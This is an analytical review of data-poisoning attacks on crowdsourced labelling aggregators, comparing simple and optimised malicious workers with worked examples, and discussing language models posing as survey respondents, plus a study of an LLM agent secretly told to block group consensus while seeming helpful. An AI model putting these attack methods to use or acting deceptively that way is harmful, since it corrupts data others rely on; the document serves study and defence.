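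The aggregator is the simplified loop from the previous section, except that all honest workers share one estimated accuracy and the loop keeps its estimates between 1% and 99% so that no weight is infinite.

| Items on which the two answer wrongly | Labels changed by the first majority vote | Weights after that vote (honest / malicious) | Labels changed in the end | Final weights (honest / malicious) |
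|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 4 | 1.01 / −0.41 | 0 | 1.87 / −4.60 |
| The four split items | 4 | 1.01 / 4.60 | 4 | 1.01 / 4.60 |
| The four split items and one unanimous item | 4 | 1.01 / 2.20 | 5 | 0.55 / 4.60 |
| Two split items and two unanimous items | 2 | 1.39 / 1.39 | 2 | 1.39 / 1.39 |

The always-wrong attack at first succeeds on the four split items, where the two malicious workers and the mistaken honest worker outvote the other two honest workers. But the malicious workers lose on all six unanimous items, so they agree with only four of the ten provisional labels and get a negative weight. On the next pass, the true label of each split item has a total weight of 2.02, compared with 0.20 for the false one, so all four labels become correct again.

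If the malicious workers answer wrongly only on the four split items, their answers become the provisional labels for those items, and they agree with everyone on the other six. They therefore match all ten provisional labels, so the loop gives them the highest weight it can, which makes the four changes permanent.

The choice of items matters as much as the number of wrong answers. Suppose both workers pick the same four items at random. On average 1.6 of these are split items, whose labels change in the first majority vote. The weighted passes raise the average to 1.7, because workers who pick three split items gain enough weight to overturn the fourth, unanimous item as well. The chance of picking all four split items is 1 in 210. A disguise that is right on a random 60% of items therefore does less than half the damage of one that puts its wrong answers on the four split items.

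In the third row of the table, adding one unanimous item slightly lowers the malicious workers' agreement at first, but they still have a combined weight of 4.39 against 3.03 for the three honest workers, so they win that item too. Under majority vote, two workers could never have overturned it. With two extra unanimous items, their combined weight is only 2.77, and they again make four changes. With four extra items, they change nothing.

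These limits depend on how the model is fitted. If the loop treats each ω as a fraction after the first vote, as the full model does, two extra items produce six changes and three extra items produce none. An attacker could find the four split items from the honest labels, but would need to run the aggregator to know how many extra items to include.

### Damage to the Dawid-Skene model

Miao and colleagues tested their attack on Duchenne Smile, Product and Sentiment. They assigned items to the malicious workers at random and averaged the results over 50 runs. They compared the attack with two simple ones. In the random baseline, malicious workers answered at random. In the inversion baseline, the attacker ran the Dawid-Skene model on the honest labels and had every malicious worker give the opposite of each label it produced. This is the always-wrong attack, except that the attacker uses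 the aggregator's labels in place of the true ones.

When 27% of workers were malicious, the optimised attack changed nearly half of the final labels on Duchenne Smile, while both baselines changed few. Labelling each photograph by coin toss would also change about half, so the final labels had almost no relation to those from before the attack. The attack had less effect on Product, and on Sentiment it changed about 2% of labels at most. It beat both baselines in every test, though only slightly when 3% of workers were malicious, and its lead shrank when the attacker could see fewer of the honest labels.

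Redundancy explains much of the difference between Duchenne Smile and Sentiment. When 27% of workers are malicious, the roughly 24 malicious workers on Duchenne Smile add about three labels to the eight that each photograph already has. The 32 on Sentiment add seven or eight to the 20 on each tweet. The honest labels on Sentiment are also much more accurate, so fewer items have votes close enough to overturn.

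The scoring rule may have held the attack back on Sentiment as well. When λ = 1, the reliability of 32 trusted workers can add up to 64 points to the score, whereas changing 2% of 1,000 labels adds 20. On Duchenne Smile, changed labels add about 1,000 points and reliability adds at most 48. The same λ therefore rewards mainly damage on Duchenne Smile but gives more weight to disguise on Sentiment. Results for a smaller λ on Sentiment would show whether the attacker gave up label changes it could have made.

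A few malicious workers can change many final labels if they label enough items. On Duchenne Smile, the attack used two malicious workers, each giving 250 labels, and changed more than 10% of the final labels (over 213). The 500 malicious labels were under 3% of all the labels. The two workers received their items at random, so on average they had only about 29 in common, and most of the photographs they labelled got a single malicious vote. Some changes may also have come indirectly, when the malicious labels altered the estimated reliability of honest workers.

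The estimates of α and β confirm that the disguise worked. When 5% of workers were malicious, those in the optimised attack had higher values of both than honest workers on all three datasets. Malicious workers' values were very low in the inversion baseline and around 0.5 in the random baseline.

One reason to be careful with these figures is that the change rate overstates the harm done by an attack that targets close items, since the aggregator is most likely to have those wrong already. If a label has a probability of 0.6 and that figure is accurate, changing it does harm 60% of the time and corrects a mistake the other 40%, so ten such changes reduce the number of correct labels by only two on average. Ten changes to items with a probability of 0.95 would reduce it by nine. Optimised and simple attacks with the same change rate may therefore do different amounts of harm.

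The choice of baselines also limits what the experiments show. The Dawid-Skene model is good at discounting workers who are random or always wrong, and neither baseline includes disguise. The experiments show that a disguised, optimised attack is far more damaging than an undisguised one. They don't show how much of the gain comes from the optimisation, or how much an attacker could get from a simple rule, such as dissenting wherever the honest vote is close.

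### Attacks on multiple-choice answers

*Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018), a second paper from the same year, extended the method to questions with more than two answers and to a different aggregator, CRH. Crowd sensing is the collection of information from people's phones, such as reports of traffic on a road. For the experiment, the researchers built an Android app that gave 30 people 19 trivia questions with four options each. People could skip questions.

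The new attack considers only two options on each question, the one that CRH chose before the attack and the runner-up. Every malicious worker starts with the answers that CRH gave on the honest data, and the search moves away from them where doing so might change the result. On a question where the honest vote is 100 to 2, the slope of the score is nearly flat, so the worker keeps the honest answer. The malicious workers therefore end up with much the same disguise, even though the score has no term that rewards reliability.

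In the baseline attack, every malicious worker always chose the runner-up answer, which would be the best possible attack on majority vote. To change 20% of the answers under CRH, the baseline needed about 21% of the workers to be malicious (about eight people), while the optimised attack needed less than 12% (about four). When 10% of the workers were malicious, the optimised attack changed 20% of the answers with ten answers from each malicious worker, while the baseline needed 18.

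The researchers also tested a targeted version, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong answer on each of 10 or 15 questions. This is harder because few honest workers may have chosen that answer. Optimisation helped less here. It usually needed one or two fewer malicious workers than voting for the target every time. The malicious workers answered only the targeted questions, so they could not build a reputation on others and could gain weight only by giving up on some of the targets.

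The test is small. With only 19 questions, a 20 per cent change rate means about four changed answers, and each further change adds about five percentage points. Halving the number of workers is still a large effect, especially as the comparison was with a simple attack that makes sensible use of the honest answers.

### Attacks on numerical answers

Fang and colleagues attacked aggregators that combine numbers. In their Emotion dataset, 38 workers rated how strongly 700 short texts expressed an emotion, from −100 to 100, and each text received ten ratings. CRH combines numbers by taking a weighted average.

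The attacker picks some target items and tries to maximise the mean squared distance between their averages before and after the attack. Each malicious rating has to stay between the lowest and highest honest ratings of the same item, so that it does not stand out. The problem is again bi-level, and the attacker again alternates between running the aggregator and taking gradient steps. Ratings are already continuous, so the attacker doesn't need a smooth stand-in or rounding.

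With 10% malicious workers and 60 target texts, the attack on CRH produced an error of 93.69 squared points. The square root is about 9.7, so the averages typically moved by about 10 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The error measures distance from the average before the attack, not from the true value, so it is the numerical counterpart of the change rate.

That shift is still substantial for the resources used. Each target text here had ten honest ratings and one malicious one. If all eleven counted equally, the malicious rating would have to be about 106 points from the honest average to move it by 9.7. Few texts are likely to have honest ratings that far apart, so the malicious workers probably had more weight than the average worker. Fang and colleagues observed this directly in a test with 20% malicious workers, who had higher weights than the honest workers.

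The optimised attack did more damage than two simple rules on Emotion and on two other datasets, one of weather forecasts and one synthetic. Under the first rule, malicious workers chose a random number within the honest range, which increased the error only slightly. Under the second, they always gave the highest honest rating. The optimised attack also did more damage than either rule against a second aggregator, the Gaussian truth model, which estimates a variance for each worker and gives less weight to workers with a high variance. The attack remained effective when the attacker and the platform started their calculations from different weights, so the attacker does not need to match the platform's exact starting point.

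Fang and colleagues, like Miao and colleagues, attribute the advantage to the malicious workers giving up on some targets to gain weight on others. The comparison may overstate the advantage, because always giving the highest rating is a poor rule. If the honest ratings of a text run from −80 to 20 and average 10, the highest is only 10 points from the average and the lowest is 90. When the weights are fixed, the most damaging rating is always at whichever end of the range is farther from the average, and an attacker who knows the honest ratings could find it without optimisation.

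### Optimised attacks since 2024

Two later attacks apply the bi-level method to systems that protect privacy by having honest workers add random noise to their answers before sending them. The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), sets the amount of noise, with a lower budget meaning more noise. Both attacks come from a group led by Zhirun Zheng, who is not the Zheng of the 2017 survey.

*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to LDP-Based Privacy-Preserving Crowdsensing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack on CRH with discrete answers, including the Duchenne Smile labels. Lowering the privacy budget from 3 to 1 raised the paper's measure of damage by 86.4%. At the lower budget, the malicious workers' wrong answers were harder to distinguish from privacy noise, and small shifts in the submitted answers changed the result more.

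In a standard way of adding such noise to a yes-or-no answer, a worker with a budget of ε sends the answer they believe with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and otherwise sends the opposite. An honest worker who is right 80% of the time appears to be right 77% of the time at a budget of 3 and 64% at a budget of 1. Their weight in the weighted vote is 1.22 at a budget of 3 and 0.57 at a budget of 1. Malicious workers do not have to add any noise, so they can keep their full weight.

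The other paper, *Defending Data Poisoning Attacks in DP-Based Crowdsensing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024), deals with numerical answers and includes the stronger simple rule that Fang and colleagues left out. In this "maximum gain" attack, each malicious worker gives the honest value farthest from the earlier average. On Emotion and a synthetic dataset, the paper's new optimised attack did more damage than this rule, random values, an older optimised attack, and SubPac, which optimises against a substitute aggregator. When the platform had no further defence, however, the new attack did only about as much damage as an earlier one that also hid behind privacy noise. At least one of the attacks it beat was designed for systems without such noise, so the results are better evidence about exploiting the noise than about optimisation in general.

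*Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) compares simple and optimised attackers in groups of language models that settle a question by discussion. Three cooperative models try to agree on a position within ten rounds while a fourth tries to stop them. The simple attacker is a language model with a hidden instruction to prevent agreement while appearing helpful. The optimised attacker learns from records of 1,000 earlier discussions to predict how the others will react, then trains a strategy against those predictions by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions. One version is given each model's type (stubborn, suggestible or neutral), and another has to infer it. This setting has no aggregator to fit, so the attacker optimises against a model of the other participants instead.

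## What each attack needs to know

The optimised attack on the Dawid-Skene model assumes that the attacker can read every honest label and knows how the platform will combine them. Few real attackers could do both, so it matters how much damage they can still do with less. An attacker's position depends on five things:

- whether it knows the true answers;
- whether it can read other workers' labels;
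- whether it knows the aggregator;
- whether its workers can choose which items to label;
- whether it knows the malicious share of the crowd, which depends on how many honest workers there are.

The table shows what each attack requires. "Helps" means the attacker can carry out the attack without that knowledge but cannot tell how well it will work.

| Attack | True answers | Others' labels | Aggregator | Choice of items | Malicious share |
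|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | no | no | no | no | no |
| Always-wrong | yes | no | helps | no | helps |
| Inversion baseline of Miao and colleagues | no | yes | yes | no | from the labels |
| Disguised, spread over all items | yes | no | helps | no | helps |
| Disguised, with a few targets | yes | no | helps | targets only | helps |
| Optimised attack of Miao and colleagues | no | yes, on some items at least | yes | no | from the labels |
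| Optimised attack of Fang and colleagues | no | yes, some on each target | yes | targets only | from the labels |
| SubPac, by Chen and colleagues | no | yes, on some items at least | no | yes | from the labels |

The share of workers who are malicious can decide whether a simple attack works. In the simplified loop, four always-wrong workers make every final label wrong when they join five honest workers, but none wrong when they join eight. An attacker that sees only its own items cannot count the honest workers, so it doesn't know which result to expect. Tahmasebian and colleagues found that the best level of disguise also varied so much between aggregators and settings that an attacker might struggle to find it.

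### Simple attacks need the right answers

Tahmasebian and colleagues say that an attacker who knows only its assigned items can carry out the always-wrong and disguised attacks. In their simulations, though, the malicious workers use the true labels to decide which answers are wrong. A real attacker has to work out the correct answers first, and its mistakes seriously weaken a disguised attack.

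If the attacker targets 10% of the items under a weighted vote and labels all the others correctly, its workers have an accuracy of 0.9, and two of them can overrule three honest workers who agree. If it knows the truth about its targets but labels the other items only as well as an honest worker, who is right 80% of the time, its workers' accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and their weight falls from 2.20 to 0.94. It then needs five workers to overrule the same three, one more than under majority vote. Just to match an honest worker's weight, it has to label 89% of the other items correctly.

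An attacker who can read the honest labels can estimate the correct answers without judging any items. The inversion baseline takes these answers from the Dawid-Skene model, which gets well over 90% of the items right on the Product and Sentiment datasets. The baseline follows a simple rule, but it uses the same information as the optimised attack.

Both simple rules that Fang and colleagues tested also depend on other workers' answers, because they take their ratings from the range of honest ratings. Simple and optimised attacks of this kind have access to the same honest labels, so when an optimised attack beats rules like these, it does so by using those labels better.

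An optimised attacker doesn't need the true answers, because it tries to change the aggregator's labels whether they are right or wrong. An attacker who also knew the true answers could skip the roughly 6% of Product items that the Dawid-Skene model already gets wrong.

### Seeing only some of the honest labels

Miao and colleagues also tested an attacker who can see all the honest labels on some items and none on the rest. The attacker's workers label only the visible items, and the attacker runs the usual search as if there were no others. Malicious workers made up 3% of the crowd, or two workers on Duchenne Smile, six on Product and three on Sentiment. The researchers varied the visible share of items from 30% to 100%.

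The optimised attack beat both baselines at every level, and it changed more labels when the attacker could see more. However, having so few malicious workers limited the damage. Even with every label visible, the change rate was at most about 12% on Duchenne Smile, 2% on Product and 1% on Sentiment. The malicious workers remained well disguised on Duchenne Smile, where their estimated reliability stayed high even when the attacker could see only 30% of the items.

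One reason the attack still works is that 30% of the items can be enough to judge the honest workers. On Product, the average honest worker gave 142 labels, of which the attacker would see about 43. For a worker with an accuracy of 0.8, the standard error of an estimate from those labels is about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 for the full set. (Both figures assume that the attacker infers the true labels correctly.)

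When the attacker can see fewer items, the test keeps the number of malicious labels the same, so each visible item receives more of them. On Sentiment, three malicious workers with 235 labels each supply an average of 0.7 labels per tweet when all 1,000 tweets are visible, but about 2.4 when only 300 are. The extra labels make each tweet's result easier to overturn, so the experiment may understate how much limited information weakens the attack.

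Fang and colleagues' attacker knows the aggregator but sees only some of the ratings on each target, and it needs no ratings of other items. It therefore has to estimate each target's pre-attack average, which it does by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample from the visible ratings, with replacement and equal in size to the visible set, and takes the sample's weighted average. It repeats this 500 times and uses the mean of the results.

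With 20% malicious workers, the damage grew as the attacker saw more ratings, and the attack beat the simple rules "in most cases". Resampling improved the attack only slightly, which is unsurprising because resampling adds no information. If all workers have equal weight, the mean over many resamples is the mean of the visible ratings.

An attacker who sees only some of a text's ratings also tends to keep its own ratings closer to the middle than the full set would allow, because it stays within the range of those it can see. If ratings are spread evenly over a scale, a text's ten ratings span 82% of it on average, but an attacker who sees three of them sees a range that spans only half.

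### Attacking an unknown aggregator

SubPac, the attack by Chen and colleagues, does not require the attacker to know the aggregator. It relies on a form that many aggregators share, in which each label from a worker adds some amount to the score of every possible final label, and the label with the highest total wins. These aggregators differ only in the amounts, as the table shows for a worker who answers 1.

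| Aggregator | Added to the score of 1 | Added to the score of 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted majority vote, with weight d | d | 0 | d |
| ZenCrowd, with accuracy 0.8 | ln 0.8 = −0.22 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | 1.39 |
| Dawid-Skene model, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.7 | ln 0.9 = −0.11 | ln 0.3 = −1.20 | 1.10 |

Only the difference affects the result, so the last column is the weight of the worker's vote. In the Dawid-Skene model, this weight depends on the answer. If the same worker answers 0, the weight is ln 0.7 − ln 0.1 = 1.95. The model also adds the logarithm of each label's overall share to that label's score. The attacker can use the same search with any of the four aggregators as the substitute, because they all fit this form.

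The search chooses which items to label and which answers to give, within a fixed budget of labels. Its score rewards changes to the substitute's final labels and penalises malicious labels that disagree with the final labels from before the attack. This penalty serves the same purpose as the α + β term in the earlier attack, but it also works when the substitute does not estimate reliability, as with majority vote.

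The search otherwise works much like the one in the 2018 attack. It has a second penalty, adjusted as the search runs, that keeps the number of labels within the budget.

Choosing which items to label helps an attacker most when few votes are close. Suppose 20 independent workers with an accuracy of 0.8 label each of 1,000 tweets. Only about ten tweets will end in a tie or an 11–9 vote. If the platform gives two malicious workers 235 random tweets each, each of those ten has a 5.5% chance of going to both workers. If the workers can choose their tweets, both can label all ten, but the attacker has to read the honest labels to find them, as in the ten-item example.

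### How well a substitute works

Chen and colleagues tried four substitutes against eight real aggregators. The substitutes were two voting methods (majority vote and weighted majority vote) and two probabilistic models (ZenCrowd and Dawid-Skene). The real aggregators were the same four plus KOS, CATD, GLAD and VI-BP.

Besides Sentiment and Product, the experiments used two datasets with ten honest labels per item. Temp has 462 questions about the order of events in a text, and rte has 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Five malicious workers each labelled half of the items, and the attacker could see every honest label. The table gives attack success rates, and its averages cover all eight real aggregators.

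| Dataset | Probabilistic substitutes, average | Voting substitutes, average | Majority vote / weighted majority vote as substitute, Dawid-Skene as real aggregator | Dawid-Skene substitute, worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temp | 26.25% | 33.1% | 0.00% / 0.00% | 22.0% |
| rte | 41.06% | 36.6% | 0.40% / 0.81% | 19.4% |
| Sentiment | 11.08% | 7.6% | 0.00% / 0.10% | 8.6% |
| Product | 55.34% | 55.9% | 5.77% / 4.07% | 45.7% |

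Chen and colleagues recommend the probabilistic substitutes. The main reason to prefer them is that attacks optimised against voting methods had almost no effect on the Dawid-Skene model on three of the four datasets. This is probably because a majority vote gives the attacker no reason to make its workers look reliable, so the Dawid-Skene model discounts their labels. The averages alone don't support the recommendation, since the voting substitutes did better on Temp and about as well on Product.

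ZenCrowd isn't a reliable substitute either. On Product, attacks optimised against it overturned only 2.2% of the Dawid-Skene model's correct labels and 0.8% of GLAD's. The Dawid-Skene model was the only substitute that never failed. In its worst result across 32 pairings, the attack still overturned 8.6% of correct labels. That was on Sentiment, where every attack did less damage.

Knowing the real aggregator did not reliably make an attack stronger. On Temp, an attack optimised against weighted majority vote overturned 14.7% of that aggregator's correct labels, while one optimised against plain majority vote overturned 55.1% of the same labels, nearly four times as many. The search evidently missed much better attacks, so these results reflect the quality of the search as much as the value of knowing the aggregator.

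The success rates also depend on how many labels the attacker can submit. The five malicious workers were less than 7% of the crowd on every dataset, but they supplied 11% of all labels on Sentiment, 20% on Temp and rte, and 45% on Product. Each Product item has three honest labels, so four malicious labels always win a majority vote. The five workers submitted 20,787 labels there and could have overturned 62% of the items by giving four wrong labels to as many items as possible. SubPac, optimised against majority vote, overturned 54%.

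### An unknown aggregator and few visible labels

In another test, Chen and colleagues also hid most of the honest labels from the attacker, who could see only 30% of the items. The attacker used the Dawid-Skene model as a substitute for the real aggregator, which was weighted majority vote. Five malicious workers, or one on the Product dataset, each labelled 30% of the items. The table gives the success rates of SubPac, the 2018 attack of Miao and colleagues, and the always-wrong attack.

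| Dataset | SubPac | 2018 optimised attack | Always-wrong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temp | 1.84% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| rte | 1.39% | 0.31% | 0.22% |
| Sentiment | 0.16% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Product | 0.30% | 0.12% | 0.20% |

SubPac did best on all four datasets but overturned few items: at most 8 on Temp, 11 on rte, 1 or 2 on Sentiment and 24 on Product. On Temp, the older optimised attack did no better than always answering wrongly, and on Product it did less damage. Its attacker had the wrong aggregator and only 30% of the honest labels, whereas the always-wrong attacker knew which answers were wrong.

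Poor visibility only partly explains the low figures. Each SubPac worker labelled 30% of the items and could label only visible ones, so it had to label every visible item and could no longer choose among them. The attacker also had fewer labels than in the substitute tests, and its success seems to rise steeply with the number of labels. Even when it could see everything, its success rate against the Dawid-Skene model was below 10% on Temp, Sentiment and Product when each worker labelled no more than 40% of the items.

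### How an attacker might get access

On a paid platform, honest workers' labels are probably the hardest thing for an attacker to get. Miao and colleagues suggest eavesdropping, which is difficult when the traffic is encrypted. Fang and colleagues point out that some data are public, such as readings that weather stations post to a shared website. They also suggest that an attacker could bribe honest workers, break into their computers or steal their passwords.

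Bribery or theft would give the attacker a different view from the one in most of these experiments. The attacker would see every label from some workers, but not necessarily every label on a given item. Reading the labels of 30% of the workers on Product would reveal all three labels on only about 0.3³ = 2.7% of items, or 225 of them. On Sentiment, with 20 labels per tweet, the attacker would almost never see a complete set. The partial-knowledge test by Fang and colleagues is closer to this situation. An attacker with an honest worker's password can also vote from that account, which may be more useful than reading its labels.

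An attacker may also be unable to see all the honest labels in time. The experiments add malicious labels to a finished set of honest ones, but a job that pays for three labels per item may close each item after the third. A malicious worker who waits to see all three would then be too late, and one who answers earlier has to work from an incomplete set.

The other kinds of access seem more plausible. Chen and colleagues note that workers on real platforms can often choose what to label, and their results suggest that a reasonable guess at the aggregator may be enough. Tahmasebian and colleagues doubt that attacks with full knowledge are a realistic threat to crowdsourcing. Their doubt seems justified for most paid labelling, but less so where the honest answers are public.

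### Language models as a source of answers

An attacker who sees only their own items still needs the right answers, and a language model can often supply them. Pew Research Center had a model judge whether people had made a good-faith attempt to answer an open survey question, a task much like labelling. Agreement, presumably with human coders, ranged from 91% to 98% across categories. Similar accuracy would be enough for the disguised worker described above, who must get 89% of the non-target items right to match an honest worker's weight.

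Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether a model could pass as a human survey respondent. The synthetic respondent used OpenAI's o4-mini and played a person with a given age, education and income. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots.

It also varied its accuracy with the education of the person it was playing. It gave the correct capital for 95.5% of US states when playing someone with a postgraduate degree, 30.0% when playing someone who had not finished high school, and 74.8% overall. A disguised attacker needs this control over accuracy because its workers have to be right on some items and wrong on others.

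This still falls short of a disguised attack on an aggregator. Attention checks have obvious answers, while a worker's reliability depends on agreeing with others on ordinary items, including hard ones. In Westwood's experiments, no other workers labelled the same items and no aggregator assigned weights.

Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses could have changed which candidate was leading in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. Changing a poll's leader is much like overturning a majority vote, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on aggregators that weight workers by reliability. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would also need accounts on the survey panels and have to be selected for the poll.

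Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that this last step is the hard part. Platforms such as Prolific track identities, devices and behaviour across many surveys, so an agent has to maintain a credible account as well as pass a single check. One author works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. The argument is still reasonable, and it applies equally to labelling platforms that keep records of their workers.

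The most recent test is Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They selected five tests that AI agents often failed and people rarely did, and gave them to respondents on seven platforms. The share who failed at least one ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% among respondents recruited through Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. (Mechanical Turk, where several of the older labelling datasets come from, stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.)

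Whether the tests caught an agent depended on whether its designer knew them. Independent experts built six agents without seeing the survey, and the tests caught them every time. Another expert, who knew the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that the tests never caught, though this expert did not try to get past one of the five, reCAPTCHA.

Zhang and colleagues consider this agent an unlikely threat because each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid only $1. But someone who wanted to change the result rather than earn money might accept that loss. At $6.23 each, the 52 responses in Westwood's calculation would cost about $324.

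A labelling attacker may not need an autonomous agent. A person with a genuine account can ask a model for each answer and click whichever label suits the attack. Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss people who get this kind of help, and many people already get it. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text while answering an open question. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of online survey data, is concerned about coordinated fraud by people who sometimes use language models.

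A model's answers do not show the attacker how honest workers voted, so they are more useful for always-wrong and disguised attacks than for optimised ones. They could also do unintended harm, because workers who rely on the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, much like the three coordinated workers who took over the simplified loop.

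## Measured comparisons of simple and optimised attacks

Most comparisons so far set an optimised attack against workers who always answer wrongly or at random, and an aggregator that weights workers by reliability copes well with both kinds of worker. Tahmasebian and colleagues (2020) gave simple attackers a better chance by letting some of them disguise themselves. They ran simple and optimised attacks on eight aggregators, with and without chosen targets. Their study still seems to be the broadest direct comparison, although its simple and optimised attackers often had different tasks.

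### How the 2020 study worked

Five of the eight aggregators appeared earlier: majority vote, the Dawid-Skene model, KOS, CRH and LAA-S. The sixth, Bayesian classifier combination (BCC), estimates each worker's error rates as the Dawid-Skene model does, but starts with a prior distribution over those rates.

The last two are majority votes with penalties. The soft-penalty vote calculates penalties only from items on which workers disagree. For each of these items, a worker's penalty is one divided by the number of workers who gave the same answer. The method then drops the workers with the highest average penalties. The hard-penalty vote assigns responsibility for each label on a disputed item to a single worker, spreading these assignments as evenly as possible. For each disputed item, it then keeps the label whose assigned worker has fewer assignments.

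The researchers used Product, Sentiment and a range of synthetic datasets. They kept all the honest workers and added malicious ones until these made up between 10% and 60% of the crowd. On Sentiment, with 85 honest workers, this meant adding between 9 and about 128 malicious ones.

| | Simple attack | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | True labels of its items | The aggregator and all honest labels |
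| Untargeted attack | Always wrong, with disguise in a separate test | Answers that change the most final labels |
| Targets on Product | 20% of items (1,663) | 1% of items (83) |
| Targets on Sentiment | 10% of items (100) | 0.5% of items (5) |
| Answers on other items in a targeted attack | Always right | Chosen by the search |
| Reward for looking reliable | None | Only against the Dawid-Skene model and BCC |

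The optimised attack extends the 2018 method of Miao and colleagues to all eight aggregators. Only the Dawid-Skene model and BCC estimate α and β, so the attack on the other six sets λ, the weight on looking reliable, to 0.

### Untargeted attacks

Under the always-wrong attack, BCC, the Dawid-Skene model, KOS and CRH resisted at first, then collapsed after the share of malicious workers passed 40% to 50%. Majority vote, the soft-penalty vote and LAA-S declined almost steadily from the start. Over the whole range of malicious shares, the Dawid-Skene model and LAA-S performed best on Product, while no aggregator was clearly best on Sentiment.

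These rankings are more useful than the figures they are based on. Tahmasebian and colleagues summarise each accuracy curve by the area under it, but the units are unclear. Over a range of 30 percentage points, perfect accuracy would give an area of 30, yet several of their figures for that range are higher.

The paper also compares each aggregator's estimates of the malicious workers' reliability with their real reliability. The Dawid-Skene model and KOS were the most accurate, and CRH was the least. The paper attributes the robustness of Dawid-Skene and KOS to this accuracy, but that can't be the whole reason, because CRH also resisted small numbers of malicious workers.

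Under the optimised attack, every aggregator's accuracy fell quickly and reached zero at a much lower share of malicious workers than under the simple attack. LAA-S did slightly better than the others. It may be more robust, or the attack's search may just work less well against a neural network.

The reported gap for majority vote is too large for better answers to explain. Once the platform has assigned the items, always answering wrongly is already the best attack on majority vote, so an optimised attack can at best match it.

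It would also run out of votes. Suppose honest workers on Product are right 80% of the time. All three honest labels are then correct on 51.2% of items, and exactly two are correct on 38.4%. Overturning the first group takes four malicious votes per item and overturning the second takes two, which averages 2.8 votes over all items. If each malicious worker labels as many items as an honest one, malicious workers can supply that many votes only when they make up about 48% of the crowd, even if they can choose which items to label.

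So either majority vote did not reach zero as early as the study's text suggests, or the optimised attackers submitted more labels than the simple ones. Tahmasebian and colleagues do not report how many labels each malicious worker submitted. If the optimised attackers submitted more, the comparison also exaggerates the value of optimisation for the other seven aggregators.

A large advantage for the optimised attack against the Dawid-Skene model is still plausible, since Miao and colleagues also found one. But the simple attack in this comparison was undisguised. The researchers tested disguise separately and did not compare the best disguised attack with the optimised one.

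BCC did worse than the Dawid-Skene model under the simple attack and better under the optimised one. Its advantage under the optimised attack may come from its prior expectations, which can stop it from putting extreme trust in a worker who seems perfect. Tahmasebian and colleagues instead suggest that BCC can counter collusion because it models correlations between workers. That seems less likely, because the version in their study also treats workers as independent, and they explicitly leave out the extensions that model how workers collaborate. Such modelling would be useful, since colluding workers can do particular harm to aggregators that assume independence, according to the survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024).

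### Disguise, redundancy and workload

In the disguise test, the researchers varied γ, the share of items that malicious workers answer correctly to disguise themselves. Majority vote became more accurate as γ rose, while the aggregators that weight workers were least accurate at some intermediate value. Above γ = 0.7, further increases improved the accuracy of every aggregator.

A moderate level of disguise does the most damage, because an aggregator can discount workers who are barely disguised, and heavily disguised workers mostly give it correct labels.

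The Dawid-Skene model and BCC estimated the malicious workers' reliability well at every level of disguise. KOS, which keeps one number per worker, was easier to mislead.

Every aggregator became more accurate when the researchers raised the number of labels per item in the synthetic data from 5 to 30 while keeping 20% of the workers malicious. Honest workers were right about 85% of the time, so about 68% of all labels were correct. If each label is correct with that probability, a majority vote is right on 81% of items with 5 labels each and 98% with 30.

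Once most labels are wrong, collecting more of them makes majority vote less accurate instead of protecting it. If half of the crowd were malicious, only 42.5% of labels would be correct, and increasing the number of labels per item from 5 to 30 would lower majority vote's accuracy from 36% to 21%.

Raising the number of labels per worker from 100 to 400 made no significant difference. With 100 labels, an honest worker's accuracy can already be estimated to within about 4 percentage points, and spotting a worker who is always wrong requires less precision than that. This result applies when all workers label more items. Miao and colleagues found that the damage grows when only the malicious workers do.

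The synthetic tests also varied how common each label was. The researchers scored these tests with F1, which combines the share of reported matches that are real with the share of real matches found. The methods based on majority vote did badly on unbalanced data, but the others still performed well.

Accuracy can stay high despite this kind of damage. Suppose 12% of pairs are matches, as on Product, and an attack leaves 10% of matches and 10% of non-matches with the wrong label. Accuracy is still 90%, but 45% of the pairs the aggregator reports as matches are actually non-matches.

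### Targeted attacks

In the targeted version of the simple attack, adding malicious workers raised overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on the targets. The Dawid-Skene model and BCC, which had resisted the untargeted attack, lost the most accuracy on the targets, while LAA-S and the soft-penalty vote lost the least.

The study's summary does not match this result. It ranks BCC as the second most robust aggregator against targeted simple attacks and the soft-penalty vote as the second most robust against targeted optimised ones. The two entries may have been swapped.

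When malicious workers are the majority on a disputed item, the soft-penalty vote's formula penalises honest workers more than malicious ones. If four malicious workers outvote two honest ones, each malicious worker gets a penalty of 1/4 and each honest worker 1/2. This contradicts Tahmasebian and colleagues' explanation that the vote holds up because it detects malicious workers in this situation. A more likely reason is that it gives equal votes to all the workers it keeps, so malicious workers' correct answers on other items do not give their wrong answers more weight.

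Surprisingly, the simple targeted attack lowered accuracy on the targets more than the optimised one did when there were few malicious workers, but the optimised attack did more damage when there were many.

### Did the simple attack really win?

Tahmasebian and colleagues suggest that the optimised attack, unlike the simple one, gives up some damage to avoid detection. With only a few targets, its workers are unlikely to be detected anyway, so giving up that damage gains nothing.

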